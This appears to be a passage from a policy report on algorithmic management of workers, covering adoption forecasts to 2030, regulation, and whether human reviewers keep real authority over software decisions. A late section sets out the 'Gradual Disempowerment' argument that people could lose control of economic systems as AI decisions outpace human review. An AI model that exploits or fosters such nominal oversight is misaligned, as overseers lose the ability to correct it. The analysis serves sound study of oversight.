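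The price of the software is the barrier most likely to fade. Suppose a scheduling system costs a firm £2,000 a year and saves each shop manager two hours a week, worth about £1,870 a year at £18 an hour. A firm with one shop would lose £130 a year by buying it, while one with ten shops would gain about £16,700. If the price fell to £1,000, the firm with one shop would gain too. Much of the remaining growth in adoption could therefore come from small firms.

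Other costs will fall more slowly. Keeping records of skills and availability up to date, training managers and correcting mistakes all take human labour, so their cost depends more on wages than on the price of computing. Cheap software also lets employers score far more work, which gives people more decisions to check. AI agents that run a whole business are still expensive, as the Stockholm café shows.

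Staff resistance will probably fade for some functions and grow for others. People get used to a program that proposes a rota, especially if it schedules around the times they can't work, but they have less reason to get used to one that lowers their pay in ways nobody can explain. Resistance could even grow as staff become familiar with a system, because it takes time to notice that its scores are unfair to some colleagues.

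Nearly half of the employers in the EU's October 2026 survey of firms distrusted AI for staffing decisions, Aloisi and De Stefano report. Better models should reduce this distrust where a firm can check the results, as it can with a sales forecast. A recommendation to dismiss someone is much harder to check, because the firm never sees how the worker would have done if she had stayed. Distrust is therefore likely to last longest for decisions such as dismissal, where the law also protects workers most.

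### Does regulation slow adoption?

Differences between countries only weakly support the claim that regulation slows adoption. The United States has fewer rules than the four European countries in the OECD's survey and a somewhat higher adoption rate. But Japan has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive, and its rate is only about half the European one. If regulation were the main thing slowing adoption, Japanese firms should be well ahead of German ones.

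Regulation could still explain why European firms use fewer kinds of tools, particularly for evaluating people. Data protection rules and works councils' powers both make it harder to score individuals than to plan shifts. But evaluation tools are even rarer in Japan, where something other than strict law must be limiting their use.

The opposite claim is that clear rules speed up adoption because firms know what they may do. This is plausible for the managers who told the OECD that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. A law that settled who was accountable would remove one reason for caution, but it could also discourage some of these managers if it made them liable.

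Regulation more clearly increases adoption when it requires employers to keep records. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states must require employers to measure each worker's daily hours with an objective and reliable system. Employers can keep these records on paper, but large ones will find software easier. This may be one reason so many European firms in the OECD's survey use software to track working time.

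Laws on work schedules can have the same effect. Oregon requires large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to publish rotas two weeks ahead. If they later cancel a shift, they generally owe the worker half the pay for the lost hours, so cancelling a five-hour shift for someone on $20 an hour costs $50. The law discourages late changes but doesn't stop employers from using software to make the rota. It makes scheduling software more useful, because a program can include the penalty in its calculations and track what the firm owes.

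Both claims about regulation can therefore be right, because they apply to different degrees of delegation. Rules that require records or predictable rotas encourage firms to buy software that records and recommends, while rules on dismissal discourage them from letting it decide alone. Because some countries are implementing the Platform Work Directive late, researchers could test the second effect by comparing how often platforms suspend workers, and for how long, in the four countries that met the deadline and in those that adopt the same rules a year or two later.

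## What adoption curves and forecasts say about speed

A new technology usually spreads slowly, then faster, then slowly again once few possible users remain. The share of users over time forms a stretched S, called a diffusion curve. Forecasters often fit such a curve to a few survey results to predict when adoption will reach a given level. This method can produce almost any date for algorithmic management, because nobody knows where the curve will level off. Earlier workplace technologies and the record of past predictions give a somewhat better idea of what to expect by 2030.

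### Three curves through the same two surveys

The most common diffusion curve is the logistic curve:

*p*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)))

- *p*(*t*) is the share of users at time *t*, such as the share of workers to whom software assigns tasks.
- *K* is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off.
- *r* is the growth rate. A larger *r* makes the middle of the S steeper.
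- *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time when the share reaches half the ceiling, which is also when it grows fastest.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

The curve follows from the assumption that firms adopt a tool because they see others using it. The number of new users each year then depends on how many firms already use the tool and how many don't yet. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to copy, and slows again near the ceiling, when few firms are left to persuade.

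*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports some evidence that firms copy their competitors. Around 80% of firms underestimated how many of their competitors had adopted AI. In an experiment, firms that learned how much their competitors had invested in AI raised their planned AI investment rates by nearly two percentage points.

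Suppose software assigns tasks to 20% of workers at the start of 2024 and 25% at the start of 2026. Many logistic curves fit these invented figures perfectly, including these three:

| Ceiling *K* | Growth rate *r* | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 31% | 37% | 51% | in the second half of 2033 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 30% | 36% | 45% | in late 2036 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 29% | 33% | 37% | never |

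Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these curves, and a third in 2028 would barely help, because the curves differ by only two percentage points that year. The curve with the lowest ceiling also has the highest growth rate, so rapid early growth is not a sign that a technology will reach everyone.

Small survey errors can also shift the forecast by years, even if the forecaster has guessed the ceiling correctly. An error of one percentage point either way is normal for a large survey. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve reaches 50% in late 2035 if the true share in 2026 was 24% instead of 25%, and in early 2032 if it was 26%, a difference of nearly four years.

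Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling on adoption from knowledge of the work itself. Software can't assign tasks that leave no digital record, which limits its use on building sites and in care homes until someone finds a cheap way to record them. The law can also set a ceiling, which is zero for the automatic suspension of platform workers in any EU country that has implemented and enforces the Platform Work Directive.

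### The European Parliament's 55.5%

In the best-known projection for Europe, De Micheli and colleagues project that the share of EU workers exposed to algorithmic management will rise from 42.3% to 55.5%. The 42.3% figure depends on a loose threshold for exposure. They assumed that, within each industry, every country would close half of the gap between its own exposure and the average of the three countries where exposure was highest. They did not use a diffusion curve.

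Suppose exposure in transport is 80%, 75% and 70% in the top three countries, for an average of 75%. A country at 45% is 30 points below that average, so closing half the gap raises it to 60%. A country at 69% rises only to 72%. The study repeats this calculation for every industry in every country and combines the results.

This rule has no time component, so it gives 55.5% whether countries need three years or thirty to close half the gap. De Micheli and colleagues call the timeframe "highly uncertain", and describe the same rise as short-term in one place and medium-term in another. They expect exposure to increase within five years, but that is their judgement and does not come from the calculation. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems* nevertheless reported that the figure was expected to reach 55.5% within the next five years.

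The rule also depends heavily on which countries lead. If closing half the gap adds 13.2 points, closing all of it would add 26.4 and bring the EU to 68.7%, close to Denmark's 70.1% in the same survey. So the projection moves the EU about halfway to Denmark's level. But Denmark was below the EU average in the Eurobarometer, so some of the gap may come from how Danes understood the questions, and buying software won't close that part for other countries.

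Chance also makes the gap look larger, which raises the projection. The survey covered about 1,000 people per country, or roughly 100 in each of the ten industries charted. If true exposure were 42% in every country, results from samples of 100 would still vary by about five points, and the three highest of 27 would average about 50%. The rule would then project a rise to 46%, even though no country was behind. Real differences between countries are large, so chance probably accounts for less than four of the 13.2 points.

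De Micheli and colleagues consider 55.5% a conservative lower bound, partly because their rule leaves out any catching up with the United States. That is a reason to expect more growth eventually, but the figure for 2030 or any other year could still be below 55.5%, particularly as they also expect national laws to slow the rise.

### Electric motors and office computers

The spread of earlier technologies is a check on how fast such shares can grow. Technologies are easiest to compare by odds, the share of users divided by the share of non-users. A share of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grow by the same percentage every year. In the first of the invented cases above, that percentage is about 15%.

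Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half of it two decades later, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The ratio of electric power to power from other sources grew by about 16% a year. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took far longer than buying a motor. Similarly, a shop that buys scheduling software but has a manager rework every rota has not yet reorganized its work around the new technology.

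Computers at work are a closer precedent, because American surveys repeatedly asked workers whether they used one. The economist Alan Krueger reported that 24.6% did in 1984 and 37.4% in 1989. A curve with a ceiling of 100% fitted to those two figures would have predicted about 76% for 2003, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found about 56%. Between 1993 and 2003, the odds that a worker used a computer grew by only about 4% a year, probably because most of those who still didn't use one were cleaners, cooks, builders and others with little need for one.

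Many of those jobs also provide little data for software today, so the spread of algorithmic management could slow in the same way. But the limit on adoption can rise. A cleaner who had no use for a desktop computer in 2003 may now carry a phone that shows her which room to clean next.

If the European Parliament's projection came true in 2030, the odds of exposure would have grown by about 9% a year since the 2024 survey. The odds of adoption grew faster than that for factory motors and more slowly for office computers in their later years, so the projected figure is plausible for 2030, even though the projection method can't determine the date.

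### What firms' use of AI adds

The use of AI by firms has grown much faster. In Eurostat's series for EU firms with ten or more employees, about 8% used AI in both 2021 and 2023, then 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Since 2023 the odds that a firm uses AI have grown by about 70% a year. Someone who extended the flat trend in 2023 would have predicted 8% for 2025 and missed the effect of cheap language models. That forecast would have been too low because the trend changed, which is also why the forecast for office computers was too high.

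At the recent pace, 78% of firms would use AI by 2030. But many firms that use it hardly depend on it. Ferrando and colleagues found in December 2025 that about 70% of euro area firms used AI in some way, while only 7% called their use significant. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 87% used AI, yet the share of significant users was much the same as among small firms. (Their 70% is far above Eurostat's 20% because they counted firms that had merely experimented.)

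Ferrando and colleagues interpret the similar shares across firm sizes as a common ceiling on intensive use, but one survey cannot show that. A share of 7% could be close to a ceiling, or it could be an early point on an S-curve that levels off near 70%. It will take later survey rounds to tell which.

AI use is a poor proxy for algorithmic management. Ferrando and colleagues found few significant AI users in transport, an industry where software already manages an unusually large share of workers.

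Diffusion curves also describe purchases better than they describe changes in how much firms delegate to software. A firm that already owns scheduling software can stop requiring a manager's approval by changing a setting. If it has 10,000 employees, the software goes from recommending to deciding for all of them in one day. The share of workers managed by software that decides could therefore jump, without the slow start of an S-curve. It could also fall just as quickly if a court or a strike makes large employers change the setting back.

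### Faster models, slower organisations

AI models are improving much faster than any of these adoption rates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

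The pace may be increasing. In another study, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with AI research.

METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

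At METR's rate of doubling, a gap of that size amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. If Naam is right about the gap's size and it stays the same, models could do in real offices by mid-2028 what they do in tests today. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon for real work lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In that case the delay would be longer, and nobody could calculate it from the test results.

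Models have also improved unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that required judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful answers, which works best when a computer can check success quickly.

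Some management decisions can be checked quickly. A shop can tell within a week whether a rota left it short of cashiers, and a developer could train a model on millions of such cases. There is no similar check on whether a warning or dismissal was right, so models will probably become excellent at writing rotas before they can judge people reliably.

Even an excellent model doesn't affect workers until an employer uses it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could become quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the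 underlying view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Their argument is strong for most of algorithmic management. Much of it needs no AI, so better models won't remove the reasons firms haven't adopted it. The pace of works councils, court cases and new laws doesn't depend on AI progress either. METR's time horizon would double more than 16 times in the five years between the proposal for the Platform Work Directive and the deadline for national laws.

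The argument is weaker for AI agents. The agent that ran the shop in San Francisco lost track of its own handbook and left the shop without a rota. These were failures of capability that newer models may well not repeat. Better AI could also reduce the organisational work, for example by updating records of staff skills or connecting a rota program to the payroll. New firms also have no old procedures to change. Ferrando and colleagues found higher rates of intensive AI use among firms founded around or after late 2022, although most such firms employ few people.

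### The record of dated predictions

The consultancy Gartner (2015) predicted that more than three million workers worldwide would have a "robo-boss" by 2018. The prediction was correct if an app that assigns rides and acts on ratings counts as a boss, because Uber alone reported 3.9 million drivers at the end of 2018. By that definition, though, robo-bosses already existed in 2015 and were spreading fast. If a robo-boss has to supervise employees in an ordinary workplace, the prediction can't be scored, because nobody counted how many workers had one.

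Gartner (2024) later made the bolder prediction that, through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle management positions. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and no survey has measured this exact outcome.

The indirect evidence is against Gartner's forecast. A firm that had used AI to remove half of its middle managers would surely call its use of AI significant, but in December 2025 only 7% of euro area firms did. For the forecast to be right about the euro area, that share would have had to triple in a year, and almost every significant user would have had to make deep cuts to management. Ferrando and colleagues also found no evidence that firms that use AI were shrinking their workforces. If a fifth of organisations had each removed half of their middle managers, and those organisations were of average size,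 a tenth of all middle-management jobs would have disappeared, and labour statistics should show it.

American teams have grown on average, but this doesn't show that the prediction was right. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the average American manager has 12 direct reports, nearly double the 2013 figure, and that a new AI division at Meta has 50 employees per manager. Much of the period since 2013 came before firms had useful language models. A few very large teams can also raise the average. If nine out of ten managers keep six reports each and the tenth goes from six to 66, the average doubles to 12.

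Gartner's prediction is therefore almost certainly wrong as written. A milder version may well be true, and Lichtenberg restates the prediction as one in five businesses planning to use AI to streamline their layers. Such loose wording makes a forecaster's record look better. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, by Gartner's own count, around 75% to 80% of its past predictions have come true.

Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

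| What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open maths problem by about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | It apparently did so in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October |
| 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Models complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | They did so by April 2026 |
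| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| No large effects on GDP or employment by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Forecasters underestimated AI capabilities the most. They also underestimated the use of AI at work, by a smaller margin of 1.7 percentage points, and they were right that the economy as a whole would change little in so short a time. This pattern supports the view that organisations slow change, but less strongly than it appears to, because the forecasts of AI use in work tasks probably covered only a few months, and an error of two-fifths is substantial over that period.

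Algorithmic management resembles the cases in the last two rows more than those in the first three. A forecaster should probably expect somewhat faster growth than seems natural, but shouldn't apply the corrections that would have worked for mathematics. The number of tasks that AI helps with is also a poor measure of who is in charge, since a worker who asks a chatbot to draft an email hasn't given up any authority over her day.

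Few forecasts about algorithmic management itself give dates. Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Euronews (2025) that the next few years would bring more sophisticated and "definitely more pervasive" algorithms at work. He is very likely right, but he gave no number or date that would let anyone test the forecast.

A better question for forecasters would use an existing survey. In 2024, 10% of EU employees told Eurofound that a program determined when they had to work. Forecasters could now give a range for the share in Eurofound's next survey, in 2030, and the result would show whether they were right, provided that the two rounds are comparable.

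### Estimates for 2030

The table gives this report's own estimates for EU employees in 2030. Each cell shows the share whose employer will regularly use software on them to at least the degree named in that column, so the shares fall from left to right. About four in five of the ranges should contain the true figure.

| Function | Records | Recommends | Decides unless a person objects | Decides alone |
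|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct: tasks | 45–70% | 25–40% | 12–28% | 8–20% |
| Instruct: shifts | 55–80% | 25–45% | 5–20% | 1–6% |
| Monitor | 60–80% | 20–35% | 5–15% | 3–10% |
| Evaluate | 50–75% | 12–28% | 5–15% | 2–7% |
| Discipline: warnings, lower pay, fewer shifts | 50–75% | 4–12% | 1–5% | 0.5–3% |
| Discipline: dismissal | 50–75% | 1–5% | under 0.5% | under 0.1% |

The figures are firmest for software that recommends tasks and shifts or flags poor performance to a manager, because surveys have measured similar uses. The ranges start from the 2024 and 2025 shares of workers and assume that the odds grow by between 4% a year, as they did for office computers after 1993, and 16% a year, as they did for factory motors. On those assumptions, automatic shift-setting rises from 24% of workers to 28–43% by 2030, task allocation from 21% to 25–39%, and performance monitoring from 19% to 23–36%.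 The table rounds these ranges and widens some of them slightly.

The other columns are based on much less evidence. No survey has asked workers whether a manager approves what the software proposes, so the two columns on the right are judgements based on how the software works in particular firms. The figures for recording rest on the assumption that most medium-sized and large employers will keep rotas, appraisals and warnings digitally.

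Software will continue to assign tasks without a manager's approval more often than it sets shifts that way, because checking each small instruction isn't worth the effort. Most of the 8–20% of workers whose tasks it will assign alone are in warehouses, call centres and delivery firms. The range for shifts in the third column is wider because so much depends on whether employers keep the setting that requires a manager to approve each rota. If rotas improve enough that managers stop editing them, large retailers could drop that requirement within a year or two.

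**Monitoring and evaluation.** For monitoring, "decides" means that software starts closer monitoring by itself, as when a van's camera saves a video after hard braking. Language models have made scoring cheap wherever work leaves a text or a recording, which could push evaluation towards the top of its range. European data protection law and works councils push it lower. The share should be higher in the United States, where firms already use many more evaluation tools.

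**Discipline.** Most workers in the right-hand columns will lose pay or shifts through a formula, without anyone issuing a warning. Dismissal stays low for reasons that better AI doesn't change, mainly the consequences of mistakes and the legal limits on automatic decisions. The range for software that recommends dismissal is higher because a firm can adopt it and still truthfully say that a person decides.

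These figures suggest that few people will work under an AI agent that runs a workplace by itself by 2030. About ten people had such a manager in the experiments of 2026. If that number grew tenfold every year, as fast as METR's time horizon, it would reach 100,000 in 2030, or about 0.05% of the EU's workforce even if all of them worked there. A single large retailer could exceed that number in a day by giving an agent authority over its existing staff. A share of 1% is therefore possible, but several of Europe's largest employers would have to give an agent authority over far more than one shop.

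## How much real authority people keep

In the estimates for 2030, far more workers are managed by software that recommends decisions than by software that makes them. This difference matters to workers only if the person who approves the recommendations can reject them and sometimes does. If a manager approves every recommendation, the software is in effect making the decisions, even though the manager keeps formal authority.

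### Sixty decisions out of 500

Suppose a supervisor has five hours a week to review 500 decisions that software has made about her staff, such as warnings, bonuses and shift changes. Each takes five minutes to examine, because she has to open the records and sometimes ask the worker what happened. Examining all 500 would take almost 42 hours, so she can examine only 60, or 12%, and the software in effect settles the other 88%. If she divided her five hours equally among all 500, she would have 36 seconds for each.

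In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever is informed decides in practice. If *E* is the probability that the boss learns enough to choose for herself, and *e* the probability that her subordinate does, the subordinate makes the decision with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Software nearly always has a proposal, so *e* is close to 1, and with *E* at 0.12 the formula gives the same 88%. But this overstates how well informed the software is. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a blind choice could turn out badly for him too, but a rota program with out-of-date records will usually produce a rota anyway.

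Under the model, a boss also has less reason to check good software. If *α* is the share of the possible benefit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite option, the gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − *αe*. When *e* = 1, better software that raises *α* from 0.8 to 0.98 reduces that gain from 0.2 to 0.02, while each check still takes five minutes. Checking less therefore makes sense for the boss. But *α* measures how well the proposals suit her, and a mistaken warning that does her no harm may later lead to a worker losing his job. Workers therefore have reason to want more review than their managers would choose.

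More than a quarter of the managers who told the OECD they used these tools could not follow the software's logic, and even an hour might not be enough for them to review a decision properly. A similar share found it unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and a reviewer who doesn't expect to answer for a mistake has little reason to look for it.

A supervisor can still control more than 12% of the decisions that matter if she chooses well which ones to review. If 20 of the 500 decisions are warnings or dismissals, she can review all 20 in an hour and 40 minutes and spend the rest of her time on a sample of the others.

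Random samples are also good at finding faults that recur. For example, a fast clock at one entrance might cause ten wrong lateness records a week. If she checks a random 60 of the week's 500 decisions, she has about a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and a 92% chance within two weeks. If she recognises the cause and can get the clock fixed, she also prevents all the later mistakes, including those she would never have opened. To do this, she needs the power to change the data or the rule, which most approval screens don't offer.

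### How often reviewers follow the software

Hiring experiments show how much a recommendation can influence someone who has the time and the right to ignore it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes for each set of résumés, and in most rounds they also saw a simulated AI's recommendations.

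| AI's recommendations for well-paid jobs | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate preference for the other group | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

Participants treated the racial groups alike when they chose without the AI, but nearly reproduced its preference when they saw its recommendations, whichever group it favoured. Even those who rated the advice as poor were 45% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only the other group. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

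The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, and the others were so evenly matched that participants lost nothing by following it. They had no mistake to catch in any single case, because the bias was visible only across many cases. The results therefore don't show that people approve nine in ten bad decisions. But this kind of bias is still a serious problem for human review, because a manager who approves one dismissal at a time can't see that the software proposes twice as many for one group of workers as for another.

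Professionals followed AI much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times over. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game of trust, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their choices had performed. A third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

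Professionals reviewing applicants followed the advice of a generic AI and a fair AI equally often, in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Someone tossing a coin would have followed it half the time, if following the advice means choosing the applicant with the higher grade. The reviewers kept a good deal of real authority, but they did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination, and some overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, as German participants preferred Germans and Italian participants preferred Italians. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

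Other research casts doubt on the value of overrides. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a review of the evidence, concludes that laypeople and public servants tend to make decisions worse when they override algorithms, and that explaining an algorithm to them doesn't improve their oversight. Relying on software can also be the right choice. In two hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), candidates whom firms shortlisted with the help of reports on AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés.

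How often a manager agrees with the software is therefore a poor measure of real authority. Two managers might each receive 100 proposed warnings, ten of them mistaken, and each reject ten. The first rejects at random and stops about one mistaken warning and nine sound ones. The second asks the workers about anything odd and stops eight mistaken warnings and two sound ones. Both agree with the software 90% of the time, but the second is much more likely to protect a worker with a good excuse. To tell the two managers apart, an employer has to know which proposals were wrong.

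### The team in Kraków

Courts have had to determine whether a company's human reviewers have any real say in its decisions. In three linked cases decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023, drivers sought information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, about automated decisions that affected them. The companies' duty to explain those decisions depended partly on whether software had made them on its own.

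Uber denied that its decisions about drivers' accounts were solely automated. It said that whenever its systems signalled possible fraud, one or more members of a risk team in Kraków investigated by hand. According to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, the appeal court found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of drivers whose accounts had depended on a conversation with the team after a temporary block. The lower court had accepted the human review, but the appeal court overturned its decision on this point, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports, so in law the decisions were solely automated.

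The ruling required that Uber's staff be able to affect the result and that Uber have some evidence that they did. Uber did not have to prove that they were right about each driver. A count of the drivers the software flagged but the team cleared might have been enough. Any employer that relies on human approval could easily keep such a count, so not having one raises the suspicion that the number is close to zero.

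The court also treated allocating rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and assigning fraud scores as automated decisions. WageIndicator notes that the drivers in the Ola case had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides. Companies could not withhold the relevant information by calling it a trade secret, according to Eurofound. In one of the Uber cases, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests but not a fourth's, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

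The drivers won an explanation they could use to challenge a dismissal, but it did not restore anyone's account. Getting it took time. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, according to the drivers' union ADCU, which supported the case.

### When review works

Reviewers sometimes correct software. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine cite child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. At the spare-parts chain, profits rose when staff could override the forecasts. The Amazon manager who asked a worker about his idle time excused part of it. In each case the reviewer probably knew something the software didn't, such as what a family had said on the phone, that a local customer's business was about to close, or how far a worker had to walk to the toilet.

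Knowledge from outside the software may help a manager more than an explanation of how the software works. The same researchers found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. A manager who understands how the software arrived at a score of 62% still has to listen to the call to find out whether the worker deserved it.

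*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to make review more than a formality. They don't depend on the quality of the AI:

- The reviewer records a judgement before the software shows its recommendation.
- The reviewer gives reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.
- The employer limits the number of cases, so that there is time to think about each.
- Someone else audits a sample of the approvals.
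- Training includes cases in which the software is known to be wrong.
- Rejecting a recommendation does not harm the reviewer's career, even if it slows the queue.

Most approval screens make it easier to agree than to disagree. If a manager has to write three sentences to cancel a warning but can send it with one click, he will send a lot of doubtful warnings when he is busy. Requiring reasons for either choice removes that difference. Having him record his own judgement before he sees the software's score goes further, because the score can't sway him. But this also takes away most of the time the software saved, so an employer might reserve it for dismissals.

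Auditors can also test reviewers on the job by planting known mistakes. If an auditor slips five false warnings into a manager's queue, a manager who catches half of all mistakes has only a 3% chance of missing all five. A manager who approves all five is almost certainly not reading them. The auditor would have to withdraw any approved false warning before it reached the worker.

A manager who carefully reviews the software's recommendations can still miss what it leaves out. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, distinguishes commission errors, in which people act on a system's wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. A manager who checks every proposed warning can prevent commission errors, but she won't notice that the software left someone off the bonus list unless she also looks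 at people it didn't propose.

### Losing control by degrees

Some researchers fear that this kind of nominal control could spread well beyond workplaces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy and other large social systems through ordinary, step-by-step adoption of AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Part of the argument is that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and AI could remove that need.

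Applied to the management of workers, the argument has four premises:

1. Employers hand more and more decisions to AI, because each one is cheaper or better that way.
2. Review becomes nominal, because decisions multiply faster than the hours available to check them.
3. People who no longer make the decisions lose the skill to take them back.
4. Firms that return to human decisions lose business to those that don't.

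If all of these hold, people will keep the formal right to overrule AI but will be unable to use it.

Owners and executives can often hand decisions to AI and still keep authority by choosing the goals. Suppose a retail chain that has left staffing to its 100 shop managers installs a rota program and sets it to keep wages below 10% of sales. Head office gains the authority the managers lose, because it no longer has to persuade them to cut hours. Most of the evidence on algorithmic management fits this pattern. People at Uber chose the acceptance rates that drivers had to reach, and people at Amazon decided that the slowest 5% of warehouse workers might face discipline. In these cases software moved authority from some people to others, and workers who want a different rule still have someone to bargain with.

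That answer depends on executives knowing what the software does with the goal. A limit on wages doesn't determine which assistants lose their shifts, and head office may never find out that the program cuts parents' hours first because they are available at fewer times. Aghion and Tirole describe companies as chains in which shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives often dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Companies have long coped with this, but in a chain of people, somebody at a lower level usually knows why the parents lost their hours, and an executive can ask. If software fills several levels, there may be nobody who knows. The objection is therefore strong for present systems, which mostly apply thresholds that people chose, and weaker for agents that work out their own rules from a broad goal.

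Even when AI systems make too many decisions for people to review properly, a firm can notice bad ones without checking them all. Queues at the tills reveal a poor rota, and shop managers already change most of the schedules that software gives them. Unfair scores and warnings produce no such obvious sign, so real control over them depends on sample checks, audits and appeals that employers have to set up.

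Skills fade without practice. Postmen at the Italian mail centre once had to know the streets to plan their rounds, and a recruit who starts with a printed route may never learn them. But much of what software now does was never a human skill, because no supervisor could have told every warehouse picker which item to fetch next. Where people did have the skill, keeping it in practice can be cheap. If software saves a shop manager two hours on each weekly rota, making one rota in ten by hand takes an average of 12 extra minutes a week, or about £190 a year at £18 an hour. A firm may still decline to pay for this if it never expects to need the skill.

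Competition can push firms to drop human review or to keep it. A warehouse that has a person approve every picking instruction is at a disadvantage. But where a manager's review of dismissals saves more than it costs, as in the earlier example, the firm that keeps the manager has the advantage. This holds only if mistakes cost the firm money, which usually requires workers who can complain effectively. Governments can also bind all competitors at once, as the EU has done for the suspension of platform workers. Obeying such a rule doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage as long as the authorities also enforce it against its rivals.

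The argument as a whole also depends on the trend continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind combine a gradual loss of human power with the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Algorithmic management depends on that assumption less than most areas do, because even simple rules can take real authority from a busy supervisor. Its spread is good evidence that human review can become a formality when decisions are small and frequent, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of whole economies. The people who set the goals have so far kept the power to change them.

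### Authority over the system

A firm's authority over its workers is different from its authority over the AI system that manages them. The second kind consists of four powers: to set the system's objective, to inspect how it works, to overrule it and to switch it off. In a chain that rents its rota program from a supplier, people might hold these powers as follows:

| Power | Shop manager | Head office | Supplier |
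|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objective | None | Chooses the targets | Decides which targets are possible |
| Inspect | Sees finished rotas | Sees settings and results | Sees the code and the model |
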